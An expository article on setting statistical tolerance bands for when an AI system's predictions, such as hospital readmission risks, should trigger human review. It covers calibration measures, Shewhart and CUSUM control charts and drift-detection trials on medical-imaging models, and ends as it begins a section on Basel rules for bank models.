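# Setting tolerance bands for when an AI's predictions should trigger human review

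## How predictions are compared with outcomes

A tolerance band is the range of disagreement between an AI system's predictions and the actual outcomes that an operator accepts without having people investigate. Hospitals, for example, use systems to estimate which patients will return within a month, and banks use models to estimate how much they could lose in a day. The outcomes arrive later and don't match the predictions exactly. Some of the difference is due to chance and would occur even with a perfect system. The rest can come from a fault in the system or from changes in the world since its developers built it.

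Checking a system once, before it goes into use, isn't enough. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes calibration drift, in which predicted and observed event rates diverge as patients, disease rates and health policies change while the equation stays fixed. A standard example is EuroSCORE, a score for the risk of dying after heart surgery. Surgical results improved quickly, and the score ended up predicting more than twice the mortality that hospitals observed (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, *Perioperative risk scores*, 2024). The revised score came out about 13 years after the original.

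### What counts as a miss

When a system predicts a single value, such as a hospital stay of 4.2 days, the prediction is nearly always wrong at some decimal place. Someone has to decide how large an error matters before calling a prediction a miss, and the prediction itself doesn't include that threshold. Analysts usually average the errors (often the squared errors) over many cases and judge the average.

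When a prediction is an interval, its confidence level gives the expected rate of misses. If the system predicts a stay of 2 to 7 days with 90% confidence, a stay of 9 days is a miss. About one in ten such predictions should miss, so the operator has reason to question the intervals only when misses are more frequent than that, or when they hardly ever happen, which means the intervals are wider than they need to be.

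A patient with a stated 10% risk of readmission either comes back or doesn't, and neither result contradicts the 10%. As Riley, Archer and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024), nobody can observe an individual's event probability, only whether the event happened. Lane (2025) gives a numerical example in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*: a prediction of 0.7 is off by either 0.3 or 0.7 on any one case, yet ten such predictions are perfectly calibrated if seven come true. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequency of events, is therefore a property of groups of cases, except when the stated probability is 0% or 100%. Any report of a discrepancy has to specify which cases it covers.

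### How far a perfect model strays

Suppose a hospital's AI system predicts a 10% risk of readmission for each of the 500 patients discharged each month. The hospital should expect 50 readmissions a month, but the actual number will rarely be exactly 50, even if every predicted risk is correct.

Count each patient as 1 if readmitted and 0 if not. With probability $p$ of a 1, the variance of that count is $p(1-p)$, here $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. If the patients' outcomes are independent of one another, the variances add up:

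$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{Np(1-p)} = \sqrt{500 \times 0.09} = \sqrt{45} \approx 6.7$$

A perfect model's monthly count falls between 44 and 56 in about two months out of three, and between 37 and 63 in about 19 months out of 20. Pooling months increases the standard deviation in patients but reduces it as a share of the expected total, because the total grows with $N$ and the standard deviation only with $\sqrt{N}$.

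| Months pooled | Expected readmissions | Standard deviation | As a share of the expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6.7 | 13.4% |
| 4 | 200 | 13.4 | 6.7% |
| 12 | 600 | 23.2 | 3.9% |
| 120 | 6,000 | 73.5 | 1.2% |

Halving the relative noise requires four times as many cases. The calculation also assumes that patients return independently of each other. A flu outbreak that sent many back together would push the standard deviation above 6.7. Differences in risk between patients have much less effect. If half the patients had a true risk of 4% and half 16%, the average would still be 10% and the standard deviation would fall only to 6.6.

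### Measures of discrepancy

Write $p_i$ for the stated probability in case $i$ and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 or 0. The simplest measure is the ratio of observed to expected events:

$$O{:}E = \frac{\sum y_i}{\sum p_i}$$

If a system predicts that 50 patients will come back in a month and 65 do, the ratio of observed to expected is 1.3, and the system has underestimated the risk. Some authors, such as Lane, divide expected by observed instead, so it helps to check which ratio is being reported.

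The calibration intercept expresses much the same thing on the scale of log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The analyst fits

$$\text{logit}\,P(y_i = 1) = \alpha + \text{logit}(p_i)$$

and reads off $\alpha$. Zero is ideal and a positive value means underestimation. With 65 readmissions the observed rate is 13%, whose log-odds are −1.90; the log-odds of 10% are −2.20; so $\alpha$ is 0.30. A real case had a larger gap. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* reports an intercept of +0.71 for a score that predicts whether the heart restarts after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Added to the log-odds, that turns a stated 10% into about 18%.

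Both measures look only at the overall level. The calibration slope $\beta$ captures whether the predictions are too spread out, through the model

$$\text{logit}\,P(y_i = 1) = \alpha + \beta \, \text{logit}(p_i)$$

A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. The slope can't be calculated when every patient gets the same 10% prediction, so suppose instead that the hospital's system predicts 4% for half its patients and 16% for the other half. These predictions imply 10 readmissions in the first half and 40 in the second. If there are actually 20 and 30, the total is still 50, so the ratio is 1.0 and the intercept is zero, but the slope is 0.30. Riley and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data on 38,642 heart attack patients, where the ratio was 1.01 and the slope was 0.72.

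Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts cases into groups by stated probability and averages the gaps, ignoring their direction:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{N_g}{N} \left| \bar{y}_g - \bar{p}_g \right|$$

Here $\bar{y}_g$ is the observed rate in group $g$ and $\bar{p}_g$ is the average prediction. In the example above, each half is off by 4 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.04. If the analyst had put all 500 patients in one group, the ECE would have been zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that grouping can conceal opposite errors within a group. A plot of the groups at least shows the direction of each gap. For readmission models, *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* sorts patients into tenths by predicted risk and plots the average prediction in each tenth against the observed rate. If a model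 is well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal.

Another problem with setting a limit on ECE is that chance can only push a perfect model's score up from zero, because ECE is never negative. With all 500 patients in one group, a perfect model in the running example averages an ECE of about 0.011 in a month. If its predictions varied slightly around 10% and the analyst split them into ten groups of 50, that average would rise to about 0.033 without any change in the model. Lane adds that measured ECE falls as the number of cases grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. A fixed ECE limit is therefore stricter on a small hospital than on a large one.

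The Brier score is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If 500 patients each have a predicted readmission risk of 10% and 50 are readmitted, the score is $(50 \times 0.81 + 450 \times 0.01)/500 = 0.09$. With 65 readmissions it rises to 0.114. With 35, which is equally far from the prediction, it falls to 0.066, because the score also depends on how common the event is. An operator who watched only the raw Brier score would therefore think a system had improved when it had begun to overestimate risk. Dividing the score by that of a model that gives everyone the observed rate, and subtracting the result from 1, removes most of this problem. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) lists this as the scaled Brier score.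 It is slightly below zero for both 35 and 65 readmissions.

For intervals, the basic measure is coverage, the share of outcomes $y_i$ that fall between the lower and upper bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}(l_i \le y_i \le u_i)$$

If 430 of 500 stays fall inside their 90% intervals, coverage is 86%. As with readmissions, the number of misses varies by chance, and well-calibrated 90% intervals should produce an average of 50 misses in 500 stays, with a standard deviation of 6.7. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) allows for this variation by setting the minimum acceptable coverage 1.645 standard deviations below the nominal level. For 500 cases the minimum is 87.8%, so 86% would fail.

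*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 language models by asking for 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions. The best model's intervals covered 79.1% of the outcomes and the worst model's covered 61.5%, while chance would explain a shortfall of only a point or two from 90%. The paper also scores the width of the intervals, because a model could get perfect coverage by always answering "between minus infinity and infinity". Its measure builds on the Winkler score, which for a 90% interval adds 20 times the distance of any miss to the width. If a model predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for 2 to 7 days, the interval scores 5 if the patient stays for 6 days and 45 if the patient stays for 9.

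### Good ranking, bad calibration

Developers often report how well a model ranks cases. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it does not show whether they are too high or too low overall. ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, had a high AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women. But its probabilities added up to about 353 malignant tumours, and surgeons found 434, a ratio of actual to predicted cases of 1.23. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced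 surgery.

Poor calibration can have large consequences when a decision depends on the predicted number. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771) but overestimated their risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

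The reverse failure is also possible. A system that gives every patient 10%, as in the running example, can be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.5, so it would not help in choosing whom to call after discharge. Tolerance bands are usually set on calibration, so a system can stay inside its band for years without being much use.

### False alarms and missed changes

Any band can fail in two ways. It can raise an alarm although the system performs as well as it did on the day of its acceptance, which is a false alarm, or it can stay quiet after a real change. For a given number of cases, making one of these rarer makes the other more common. In the running example, suppose the true risk rises from 10% to 13% while the system goes on saying 10%:

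| Monthly counts accepted without action | False alarm in a month, if the true risk is still 10% | Change missed in a month, if the true risk is now 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 44 to 56 | 33% | 13% |
| 37 to 63 | 4% | 43% |
| 30 to 70 | 0.2% | 77% |

None of these rows is a good option, and setting the limits differently, as control charts do, won't solve the problem, because a single month has too few cases. If the hospital pools four months and accepts totals from 174 to 226, its false alarm rate stays near 4% per check and the chance of missing the rise drops to about 1%. But four months is a long time to give patients the wrong number, and detection takes even longer if the change begins halfway through that period.

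The number of cases the operator needs depends on the measure. Lane reports that even the better binned estimators of calibration error require at least 500 cases to detect a 10% error reliably, and 10,000 to detect a 2% error. Counting events requires fewer cases because it tests only the overall rate, but it misses errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too high for some patients and too low for others. If the event rate rose from 10% to 12%, the count over 3,000 patients, or six months in the example, would be more than three and a half standard deviations above the expected count.

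### Clear is not the same as harmful

A discrepancy can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. If a model predicts a 10% readmission risk for each of a million discharges, the expected number of readmissions is 100,000, with a standard deviation of 300, so chance would almost never produce 101,000. The true risk would then be 10.1%, and it's hard to think of a decision about a patient that the difference would change. Lane makes the general point that with a big enough sample, a test will inevitably reject perfect calibration, because no real model is perfectly calibrated.

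A ward with 50 patients might have 5 expected readmissions and 8 observed. Even if the model were perfect, 8 or more readmissions would occur about one time in eight, so the difference would not be significant on any conventional test. But if the ward's true risk is 16%, staff are planning for far too few returning patients. In their 2024 overview, Van Calster and colleagues warn against treating a non-significant result in a small sample as proof of good calibration.

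The harm a discrepancy does depends mostly on where it falls in the range of predicted risk. In the heart attack data of Riley and colleagues, the model overstated the risk of death for patients with predicted risks above 30%, whose actual risks were 5 to 30 percentage points lower. They judge that this would hardly alter anyone's treatment, because doctors treat a high and a very high risk alike. Calibration was very good between 5% and 10%, where predictions were more likely to affect treatment decisions. A band that counts every percentage point equally would misjudge this model. Setting the width of a band therefore requires a statistical estimate of chance variation and a separate, nonstatistical judgment of how much error the decision can tolerate.

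After an alarm, the operator also has to choose a response. They can review the cases and change nothing, or recalibrate, which means adjusting the stated probabilities without changing the underlying model. For instance, adding 0.30 to the log-odds in the running example turns each 10% into 13%. They can also retrain the model, wholly or partly, on newer data, or withdraw the system temporarily or permanently. Recalibration is often enough when the model still ranks cases well. It brought ADNEX's ratio from 1.23 to 1.00 and left its AUROC at 0.91.

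### Bands on results and referral of single cases

"Human review" can also mean passing individual cases to a person when the system's confidence is low, as many systems do. The hospital might have a nurse read the file of every patient whose risk the system puts between 40% and 60%. This rule applies to one case at a time, before anyone knows the outcome, and relies on the stated probability being accurate. A tolerance band tests that accuracy against accumulated results.

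The referral rule can't be used to test whether the system's confidence is justified. If the system becomes overconfident, it will refer fewer doubtful cases to the nurse, and the drop in referrals will look to her like an improvement. Only comparing its predictions with the outcomes of enough patients can show that it is overconfident.

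## Control charts and bands set from chance variation

Factories had to set tolerance bands long before hospitals had AI systems. No machine makes two parts exactly alike, so someone has to decide how large a deviation justifies stopping the line. Quality engineers settled on acting only on variation that chance doesn't explain, an idea that took shape at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, calls a process controlled when past experience lets people predict, at least within limits, how it will vary. His first illustration is handwriting. If someone writes the letter "a" ten times, the letters will differ slightly but still look like the same person's writing.

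Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, apply the same distinction to hospital AI, using quality engineers' current terms. Common-cause variation is the predictable, unavoidable scatter of a system, and special-cause variation is an unexpected change in it. In their example, the manufacturer of a system that forecasts blood pressure expects forecasts to fall within 5 mmHg of the real value 95% of the time. Errors that match this specification are acceptable. If the hospital then adopted new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, this would change the link between a patient's medication and later blood pressure, and the forecasts might go wrong in a new way. Monitoring should raise an alarm only for this new kind of error.

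### Why adjusting a sound system makes it worse

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who built on Shewhart's work, devised an experiment to show that reacting to every miss does damage. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to get it to stop as close as possible to a target. After each drop, the person can leave the funnel alone or move it to correct for the last miss. Deming called such corrections "tampering" when nobody had first studied what caused the variation.

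Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, compares four rules for moving the funnel. Under the first, the funnel stays over the target and the marbles scatter around it with a constant spread. The second rule sounds like common sense: if the marble stopped 3 cm too far right, move the funnel 3 cm left. Write $F_k$ for the funnel's distance from the target at drop $k$, $\varepsilon_k$ for the chance error of that drop, and $Z_k = F_k + \varepsilon_k$ for the place where the marble stops. The rule moves the funnel to $F_k - Z_k = -\varepsilon_k$, so the next marble stops at

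$$Z_{k+1} = \varepsilon_{k+1} - \varepsilon_k$$

Each miss now contains two chance errors instead of one. If a single error has variance $\sigma^2$, the misses have variance $2\sigma^2$, and their standard deviation is 41% larger than it would have been without corrections. A quiz on this rule in Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives a rounder figure of 50%.

The other two rules are worse. One places the funnel opposite the last miss, measuring from the target instead of from the funnel's current position, and the marbles swing from side to side by growing amounts. The other places the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped, and the marbles drift away from the target. In both cases the variance grows by $\sigma^2$ with every drop.

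A hospital would be following the second rule if it reset its AI system every month to match the previous month's results. Suppose the true readmission risk is 10% and stays there. One month, 58 of the 500 patients happen to come back, and analysts raise the prediction to 11.6%. The next month, 45 come back, and they lower it to 9%. The monthly discrepancy is now the difference between two chance results, and its standard deviation rises from 6.7 patients to 9.5. Patients with identical records also get different predicted risks depending on the month of their discharge.

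This is a strong argument against recalibrating on every new batch of outcomes, but it applies only to a system that is still sound. EuroSCORE kept predicting mortality at the rates of an earlier era of heart surgery, and leaving it unchanged was a mistake. The quality engineer therefore needs a way to tell, from the results alone, whether a system is still sound.

### Three standard deviations

Since nobody can avoid both false alarms and missed changes, Wheeler and Neave (2015) argue that the realistic aim is to keep down the total loss from the two.

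Shewhart set his limits with that in mind. Let $P$ be the probability that a sound process gives a result inside the limits. After $N$ samples, inspectors will have looked for trouble that didn't exist about $(1-P)N$ times. Wider limits save some of those searches at the price of more missed trouble, so somewhere there is an economic value of $P$. Shewhart thought that nobody could calculate it exactly, partly because the full distribution of the results is hardly ever known, so he proposed symmetrical limits at the expected value plus or minus $t$ standard deviations. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that

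$$P > 1 - \frac{1}{t^2}$$

whatever the distribution. For $t = 3$ that is at least 89%, and for the bell-shaped normal distribution the figure is 99.7%, or about three false alarms in 1,000 checks.

Shewhart chose 3 from experience. According to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, he had found that it roughly balanced the two costs across a wide range of industrial processes. Wheeler and Neave likewise stress that no specific calculation produced the number. In *Why Three-Sigma Limits?*, Wheeler points to the word "economic" in the title of Shewhart's book, explaining that it is worthwhile to look for a cause when a result falls outside the limits.

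The book includes cases that support this. In one, Shewhart divided 204 measurements of electrical insulation into 51 groups of four and plotted the group averages. Some fell outside the limits, and engineers then found and removed the causes. But the choice of three standard deviations was based on experience in manufacturing, where a needless search and a missed fault have different consequences than they do on a hospital ward. A hospital that uses the same limit is accepting a trade-off between those two errors that was chosen for manufacturing.

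Shewhart also warned that a short history makes limits less reliable. He estimated that limits based on only two groups of four measurements would give false alarms in perhaps five of 100 checks, instead of three in 1,000. A short history is less of a problem with a system that states probabilities, because the hospital can calculate the expected number of events and the standard deviation from the predictions and draw limits in its first month.

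### Limits for the readmission example

For the hospital's monthly count of readmissions, Shewhart's limits are

$$50 \pm 3 \times 6.7 = 50 \pm 20.1$$

The hospital accepts any count from 30 to 70 and investigates the rest. A sound system leaves this band in about 0.23% of months.

Quality engineers usually express such a chance as an average run length, the average number of checks until an alarm. When checks are independent and each has the same probability $q$ of an alarm,

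$$\text{ARL} = \frac{1}{q}$$

For the sound system that is $1/0.0023$, or roughly 430 months. The hospital would waste one investigation in about 36 years.

Suppose the true risk rises to 12% while the system goes on predicting 10%. The average monthly count becomes 60, with a standard deviation of 7.3. An upward alarm still needs at least 71 readmissions, and the probability of that in any one month is about 7.7%. The average run length is therefore $1/0.077$, or 13 months, during which about 130 more patients will have come back than the system predicted. The chance that two full years pass without an alarm is about 15%.

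The chart is this slow because it treats every month separately. A run of 62, 65, 59 and 66 readmissions would make most people suspicious, but each count is inside the band, so a chart with only these limits gives no signal. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend Shewhart's charts for detecting isolated errors, and methods that analyse a whole stream of results for detecting lasting changes.

### Adding up small deviations

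In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published such a method, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total of deviations in one direction and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The hospital in the readmission example would set it up as follows.

The first ingredient is the target $\mu_0$, the value expected from a sound system. Here it is 50 readmissions a month.

The hospital next chooses the smallest shift worth catching quickly. Suppose it decides that a rise in risk from 10% to 12% matters, which corresponds to a count of $\mu_1 = 60$.

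The reference value $K$ is half that shift:

$$K = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{2} = 5$$

Half is the right fraction because of how evidence accumulates. If counts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm of the likelihood of a count $x$ under the shifted mean, divided by its likelihood under the target, is

$$\ln\frac{f(x;\mu_1)}{f(x;\mu_0)} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(x - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right)$$

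This is positive when the count is above the midpoint, 55, and negative when it is below. A count of 53 is therefore evidence against the shift, even though it is above target.

Each month the analyst adds the new count's distance from 55 to the running total, and resets the total to zero if it would turn negative:

$$U_i = \max(0,\; U_{i-1} + X_i - \mu_0 - K)$$

The reset stops a long good period from offsetting a later deterioration and hiding it. A second chart of the same kind, with the signs reversed, detects falls.

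Last comes the limit $H$. The hospital picks it from the average run length it wants when nothing is wrong. With $H = 22$, upward false alarms come about once in 45 years, roughly as seldom as with the monthly limit of 70. Here are five invented months after a rise in risk:

| Month | Readmissions | Count minus 55 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 63 | +8 | 11 |
| 3 | 52 | −3 | 8 |
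| 4 | 66 | +11 | 19 |
| 5 | 61 | +6 | 25 |

The total passes 22 in the fifth month, although no single count comes close to 71. On average, a rise to 12% also takes about five months to detect. The next table compares the two charts for other sizes of change, using a normal approximation for the CUSUM.

| True risk | Average months to an upward alarm, monthly limit of 70 | Average months to an upward alarm, CUSUM |
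|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | about 550 | about 550 |
| 11% | 63 | 19 |
| 12% | 13 | 5 |
| 13% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 16% | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The CUSUM detects small lasting changes much faster and a large jump slightly more slowly. An operator worried about both can run the two charts together, but this produces more false alarms.

### Allowing for each patient's risk

A chart of raw counts works when every patient has the same predicted risk. When patients differ, the count can rise just because the hospital has admitted sicker people. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, addressed this problem in heart surgery with a chart that adds a score after every operation. The score depends on the risk of death estimated beforehand.

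The shift to catch is now a change in the odds, $p/(1-p)$, instead of in the count. If $R$ is the factor by which the odds rise and $p_t$ is the estimated risk of patient $t$, the score is

$$W_t = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{R}{1-p_t+Rp_t} & \text{if the patient dies} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1}{1-p_t+Rp_t} & \text{if the patient survives} \end{cases}$$

An outcome counts for more when the patient's risk made it less likely. With $R = 2$, the death of a patient with a 2.5% risk adds 0.67 and survival subtracts 0.024. For one of the high-risk patients in the study, death adds only 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43.

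Steiner and colleagues used records of 6,994 operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998. They fitted the risk model to the first two years and ran the charts on the rest. Estimated risks ranged from 2.5% to 86%, so a surgeon's death rate depended heavily on the mix of patients. Trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5%, against 6.6% overall, and an unadjusted CUSUM signalled in March 1995 that they were doing better than their peers. The risk-adjusted chart gave no such signal, because the trainees had been operating on easier cases. For one experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart signalled a deterioration late in 1994, but the adjusted chart did not. Without the adjustment, the centre would have spent time investigating two false signals.

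They set the limit at 4.5, so a sound process would run for an average of about 9,600 patients before a false alarm, or nine years at that centre's rate. If the odds of death doubled, the alarm came after an average of 215 patients. A CUSUM of observed minus expected deaths, tuned to the same false alarm rate, took 485 patients. This agrees with a theorem they cite, that scores based on the log-likelihood ratio detect the chosen change soonest among all schemes with equally rare false alarms. In *Debate*, Woodall and Steiner also found in simulations that the risk-adjusted CUSUM did much better than a widely used running plot of surgical results, and they warn that pooling outcomes over long periods can delay detection.

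The chart depends on accurate risk estimates, so Steiner and colleagues tested it by refitting the risk model to 1,000 random resamples of the early data. The trainees' chart stayed clear of the upper limit even in unfavorable resamples. The experienced surgeon's chart briefly crossed the limit in mid-1995 in the worst few percent of resamples.

An operator of an AI system can use the same arithmetic to test the model's predictions, which in the readmission system are the stated risks. In surgery, the analyst instead trusts the risk model and uses the chart to test the surgeon. An excess of readmissions could mean that the model is out of date or that the wards have started sending people home too early, and the chart can't show which. In either case, the stated 10% is wrong for the patients who now receive it.

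### A chart for calibration

The surgical chart watches for one kind of error, a rise or fall in the odds that is the same for everyone. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, extend it to predictions that are too extreme or too timid. They describe miscalibration with two numbers, a shift $\delta$ and a scale $\gamma$, which turn a stated probability $x$ into

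$$g(x;\delta,\gamma) = \frac{\delta x^\gamma}{\delta x^\gamma + (1-x)^\gamma}$$

On the log-odds scale this is simply

$$\text{logit}\,g = \ln\delta + \gamma\,\text{logit}\,x$$

so $\ln\delta$ and $\gamma$ play the part of the calibration intercept and slope. If both $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are 1, the predictions are calibrated. With $\delta = 2$ the true odds are twice the stated odds, and a stated 10% means 18%. With $\gamma = 1/2$ the predictions are too extreme, and a stated 10% means 25% while a stated 90% means 75%.

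The operator picks the values of $\delta$ and $\gamma$ that would be important to detect quickly. At each check $t$ the chart compares two explanations of the new outcomes, one in which the stated probabilities $p_{it}$ are right and one in which the adjusted probabilities $g_{it} = g(p_{it};\delta,\gamma)$ are:

$$W_t = \sum_i \left[ y_{it}\ln\frac{g_{it}}{p_{it}} + (1-y_{it})\ln\frac{1-g_{it}}{1-p_{it}} \right]$$

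The total accumulates as before, with $S_t = \max(0, S_{t-1} + W_t)$. With $\gamma = 1$ and one case per check, this is Steiner and colleagues' surgical chart. The method needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so a hospital can apply it to a commercial product without access to the model's internals.

Franck and colleagues replace the fixed limit $H$ with one recalculated at each check. A fixed limit gives a steady rate of false alarms only if the mix of predictions is also steady, because a few confident predictions can move the total much more than many cautious ones. At each check, their procedure simulates thousands of sets of outcomes, assuming the current predictions are right. It adds the resulting scores to the totals of earlier simulated runs that haven't raised an alarm, and sets the limit so that only a small share $\alpha$ of the new totals exceed it. It then drops the runs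 above the limit and keeps the rest for the next check. A sound system therefore has about the same probability of a false alarm at every check, provided it has had none so far.

Setting $\alpha = 0.005$ should give a false alarm every 200 checks on average. In simulations with calibrated predictions, the average ran from 205 to 234 checks, so false alarms were slightly rarer than expected. When the odds or the scale were off by a factor of two, the alarm came after 14 to 43 checks. The delays were shortest in runs with several cases per check.

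The time to a false alarm varies widely around its average. If a chart is designed to average 200 checks before a false alarm, in theory a tenth of false alarms will come within the first 21 checks and half within 138. A hospital that checks daily and gets an alarm in its third week therefore can't rule out chance, even though the chart is designed to average one false alarm in 200 days.

These simulations also slightly overstate the method's performance. The predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but many medical risks are low, and when events are rare, each case usually provides less information about whether the odds have doubled. The chart was also always set to detect exactly the error that the simulation had introduced.

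The second test used CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small pictures. A neural network estimated the probability that a picture showed a vehicle rather than an animal. Its raw scores were much too confident. The fitted scale was 0.17, so a score of 99% corresponded to a real probability of about 66%. Franck and colleagues recalibrated the scores on 2,500 pictures. They then monitored the remaining 7,500 with a very strict $\alpha$ of one in 100,000, and the chart raised no alarm.

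Franck and colleagues then trained and recalibrated another network on pictures without birds or aeroplanes. The first 3,500 monitored pictures had none either, and the chart again raised no alarm. From picture 3,501 onwards, half of the pictures showed birds or aeroplanes, and the alarm came at picture 3,533. That is fast, but the change was abrupt and large, and they expect longer delays when new kinds of object appear only now and then. The network was also well calibrated by design when monitoring began, because the recalibration pictures came from the same pool as the monitored ones.

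Machine-learning software often includes a CUSUM under the name Page-Hinkley test. Franck and colleagues point out that its users mostly set the target to the average of all observations so far. This is a poor choice for a tolerance band because, if performance declines slowly, the average declines with it and the chart hides part of the change. Steiner and colleagues make the same complaint about an earlier surgical monitoring scheme that kept updating its standard of good performance.

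### Trials on medical-imaging AI

A daily performance measure is the natural thing to chart for many AI products. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) did this for breast cancer detection, using mammograms from the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset. They introduced a sudden change and charted the share of examinations that the model called negative. When the change was 1.5 times the measure's standard deviation, the CUSUM detected it within an average of 5 days, with about 293 days between false alarms. With 40 examinations a day, they expect almost no false alarms in a 60-day period. The share of negative results is available before anyone knows who has cancer, but it can show only that the model's answers have changed, not that they have become wrong.

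An earlier 2024 conference paper by Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, shows how much depends on the settings. It charted specificity, the share of healthy patients the model correctly calls negative. A prize-winning detection model read 100 cancer-free examinations a day for 60 days. For another 60 days it read images altered by a noise filter, as might happen if a clinic changed its software. Specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, a rise of about 1.5 standard deviations. Here $k$ and $h$ are $K$ and $H$ divided by the standard deviation.

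| $k$ | $h$ | Average days to detect the change | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 990 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 | 14,979 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 | no false alarms |

The second row has fewer than a third of the first row's false alarms, with one extra day of delay. The large numbers in the last column are unreliable because they are based on very few false alarms. The experiment had 1,000 runs, each with 60 days before the change, so the figure of 14,979 comes from about four false alarms. The runs also reshuffled the same 12,800 examinations.

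An average of 285 days between false alarms is probably tolerable for one chart, but a radiology department with 20 such charts would get a false alarm about every two weeks. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in a trial with two commercial chest X-ray products. They used risk-adjusted CUSUMs to check whether each product reported each finding more or less often than expected from the patients' age and sex. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole study. Across 898 X-rays at one hospital trust, one product set off alarms for three findings and the other for one. The researchers didn't correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some of these alarms may be due to chance. Other procedures limit the chance of any false alarm over a system's whole life.

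### Who chooses the shift

All these charts require the operator to decide which change is worth catching before the calculations can start. A critic may object that the tolerance band therefore still depends on human judgment.

Using Shewhart's three-standard-deviation limits still involves deciding which error to tolerate. With 500 patients a month, the underlying readmission rate has to reach about 14% before an average month reaches the upper limit. With 5,000 patients a month, it only has to reach 11.3%. The hospital's size therefore determines which error it tolerates, and that is hard to defend as a medical policy. A CUSUM at least requires the operator to specify how large an increase the chart should detect.

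A wrong guess about the size of the shift usually does little harm. The readmission chart, designed to detect a rise to 12%, also caught a rise to 13% sooner than the monthly limit did. Large mismatches can delay detection more. In the 2024 simulations of Prathapan and colleagues, a drop of 0.6 standard deviations took 26.5 days to detect with $k = 0.6$ and 184 days with $k = 1$, although the second setting also gave far fewer false alarms. A chart designed for the wrong kind of shift may never signal. When Franck and colleagues tried four charts on the birds and planes, the charts designed to detect a higher event rate or overly extreme predictions signaled, but those designed for the opposite errors never did. They recommend running several charts when nobody knows how calibration will fail.

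Before settling on an acceptable false alarm rate, a team can test it in *AIM-CU*, a free tool from DIDSR researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration. The tool calculates the CUSUM settings for that rate and estimates how long changes of different sizes would go unnoticed.

Specifying the smallest shift that matters also protects large operators from trivial alarms. With a million discharges, a harmless rise from 10% to 10.1% would put the count above the three-sigma limit of 100,900 and trigger an investigation on a Shewhart chart. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 12% subtracts 110,000 from each count of about 101,000, so its running total, which cannot fall below zero, stays at zero.

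Statistics can't determine what size of change the chart should detect. Steiner and colleagues liken the choice to fixing the smallest clinically important effect before a drug trial, and Franck and colleagues suggest asking experts in the field. In practice, people tend to copy the doubling of the odds from the surgical study, as Luis and colleagues did for chest X-rays. For the readmission system, doubling the odds would mean 91 returning patients a month instead of 50, and most hospitals would want to know well before the number rose that high. It would be better to base the choice on how much a missed rise would harm patients and how much staff time a needless review would take.

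## Fixed zones with fixed consequences in the Basel rules for bank models

A hospital that sets up a CUSUM chooses which change to catch, how many false alarms to accept and what to do after an alarm. That freedom is a problem when the operator loses money by admitting that its model is wrong, as banks do. Regulators let some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital (money that can absorb losses) they must hold against their trading. A model that understates risk lets a bank hold less capital, so a bank that set its own tolerance band would have a reason to make it wide.

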